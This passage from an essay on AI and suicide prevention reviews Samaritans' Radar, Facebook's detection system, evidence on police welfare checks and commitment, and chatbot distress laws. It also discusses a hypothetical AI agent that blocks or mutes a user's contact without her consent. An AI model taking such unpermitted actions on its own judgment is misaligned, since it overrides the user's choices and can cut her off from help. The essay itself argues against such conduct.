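Two earlier systems acted on signs of distress without asking the person concerned. In October 2014, the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app for Twitter users who wanted to look after their friends. After a user signed up, Radar searched the posts of everyone that user followed for phrases such as "help me" or "hate myself", and emailed the user when it found one.

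Subscribers to Samaritans' Radar app had consented, but the people whose posts it scanned had not, and the app didn't tell them when it sent an alert about them. Samaritans pointed out that the posts were already public. Critics replied that posting publicly does not amount to agreeing that software should search the posts for signs of mental illness. They also noted that anyone could subscribe, including a bully or a stalker, who could then have been alerted when their target was at their lowest. Samaritans suspended the app after about nine days and later closed it for good.

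Radar alerted anyone who had subscribed, while Trusted Contact alerts only someone the user has chosen. This difference matters more than detection accuracy, because a more accurate Radar would have been more useful to a stalker.

Facebook began using AI to look for suicidal posts in 2017. Its software analyzed people's posts and friends' responses, such as "Are you OK?" Trained employees reviewed the flagged posts. They could show the user sources of help or, if the danger seemed immediate, contact local emergency services, who might send police to the user's home. Facebook reported more than 100 such visits in one month of 2017, and its founder Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in a year.

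Facebook did not run the system in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter, and users elsewhere could not opt out. The company never published data on how many of the 3,500 people were in danger or what happened to them. Some of them may well be alive because of the system, but the number of visits alone doesn't show this.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private.

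### What happens when the police arrive

A police welfare check can save the life of someone who has taken an overdose and cannot call for help. It is much less clear how often these visits help people who are only thinking about suicide. There seem to be no randomised trials of police welfare checks, and such trials would be hard to justify.

Crisis lines offer some guidance because their staff can talk to a person before deciding whether to act without consent. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls to the US national suicide line from people whom staff considered at imminent risk. Staff persuaded the caller to cooperate in staying safe on 76% of the calls and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 25%. Trained staff could usually avoid acting against the caller's will, even when they considered the risk imminent.

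Police visits can also go badly. Saleh, Appelbaum and colleagues (2018) found that people with mental illness made up nearly a quarter of those who died in encounters with US police in 2015. That figure doesn't give the risk of any one visit, which is probably small, and it is weak evidence about countries whose police rarely carry guns. A less severe harm is that someone who finds officers at her door after confiding in an app may never confide in one again.

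A visit may lead to a compulsory stay in hospital. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied people whom doctors in a Pennsylvania county had assessed for compulsory hospitalization. Some doctors commit patients more readily than others, and patients are assigned to doctors more or less by chance, so the researchers could estimate the effect of committal in borderline cases. For these patients, committal nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months.

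This result does not apply to patients whom every doctor would commit, and a hospital stay may save their lives. But software that monitors millions of users would produce many doubtful cases. The evidence therefore favours starting with a conversation, then involving someone the person has chosen, and calling the emergency services only when their life appears to be in immediate danger.

### Laws that require a response to distress

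Legislators have begun to require some response. According to JCOTS, 16 US states had passed laws on chatbots by the end of July 2026. New York was first, requiring "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. California followed with SB 243, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*. In September 2026, California's governor signed another law, SB 1119, which adds protections for people under 18. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving advice from ChatGPT, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

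China's rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Five government agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The table includes a bill that Virginia has considered but not passed.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the company has to do | Does anyone else find out? |
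|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | No |
| California, SB 1119 | The chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor | Alert the parents | Yes |
| China, extreme emotion | The provider finds that the user's emotions are extreme | Produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help | No |
| China, extreme danger | The user clearly shows a danger to life, or faces or has suffered a major loss of property | Intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact | Yes |
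| Virginia, SB 796 (proposed) | The user shows signs of a mental health crisis | Show crisis information and try to notify emergency services within 24 hours | Yes |

SB 243 requires the least. A company must publish a procedure and show a message that refers the user to help, which the user can ignore. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many of these referrals they made, without identifying anyone. These public counts won't show how many people the referrals helped. The law exempts bots that companies offer only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it might not cover an agent that only sorted Ruth's mail. JCOTS reports criticism that the long list of exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots.

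SB 1119 goes further by involving parents, and a company that fails to act could face legal liability, Lecher reports. This gives companies a reason to send too many alerts, since a missed threat could lead to a lawsuit and a false alert usually would not. Another California bill, which CalMatters' *AB 1988* summarises, would require a "crisis interruption pause" when a user's statement, read in context, shows an intent to harm someone. A pause involves nobody else, but it could cut off the conversation when the user most wants to talk.

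China's rules come closest to regulating actions based on an inferred feeling. When emotions are extreme but nobody is clearly in danger, the provider only has to change what the AI writes, and it has to contact another person only in more serious cases. The final text, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires providers to respect users' privacy while identifying these risks but sets no standard of accuracy.

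A draft from December 2025 would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final rules drop the explicit takeover but broaden the emergency contact requirement. The draft required a contact only for minors and elderly people, while the final rules tell providers to collect information such as a guardian or emergency contact from users in general. This is a weaker form of consent than OpenAI's, because users must name someone to register and the rules do not require that person to agree.

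The provision about property also covers more than the usual emergencies, such as when someone is about to send her savings to a swindler. Contacting her family would be soft paternalism, because she is mistaken about who will get the money. It would be hard paternalism if she understood that an investment was risky and wanted to make it anyway.

None of these provisions requires a company to block one of the user's contacts. The Chinese rules even prohibit providers from excessively catering to users in ways that damage their real relationships, a ban that Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) also lists. The ban concerns emotional dependence on the AI and may not cover blocking a contact, but an agent that hid a user's friends from her could do the same kind of damage.

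### After an upsetting evening

Almost none of the many people who have a miserable evening after a breakup die because of it. Breakups do sometimes precede suicides, and a defender of the block could argue that Colin's messages might push Ruth towards one. But if that possibility were enough to justify acting without permission, an agent could use it to defend nearly anything it did for an unhappy user.

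To prevent suicide, Trusted Contact, the alerts to parents and the Chinese rules all bring another person in, while a block removes one. If Ruth typed that she wanted to die, her agent should take her seriously, give her the number of a crisis line and ask whether she would like to call her sister. Silencing Colin might spare her another insult, but it would not address the danger. If the agent misjudged who was upsetting her, it could cut off the person most likely to help.

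The threat variant does involve a risk of serious harm. But an emergency justifies only an action that is likely to reduce the danger, and specialists in domestic abuse disagree about whether blocking reduces it. The agent would do better to make sure Ruth sees the threat, keep a copy, and help her reach an abuse service or the police.

The remaining argument is that a mute until eight is too small to need permission. Friends take small liberties like this, and Feinberg allows a brief interference to find out what someone really wants. But the agent can usually find that out by asking. If Ruth doesn't answer, the mute may still do more good than harm that night, as long as the agent tells her at once and lets through anything about her daughter. It is still an intrusion she didn't agree to, and an agent can repeat it every night for millions of users, whereas a friend does it once and sees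 how she reacts. The company could avoid the problem by offering Ruth the rule in advance, when she is calm.
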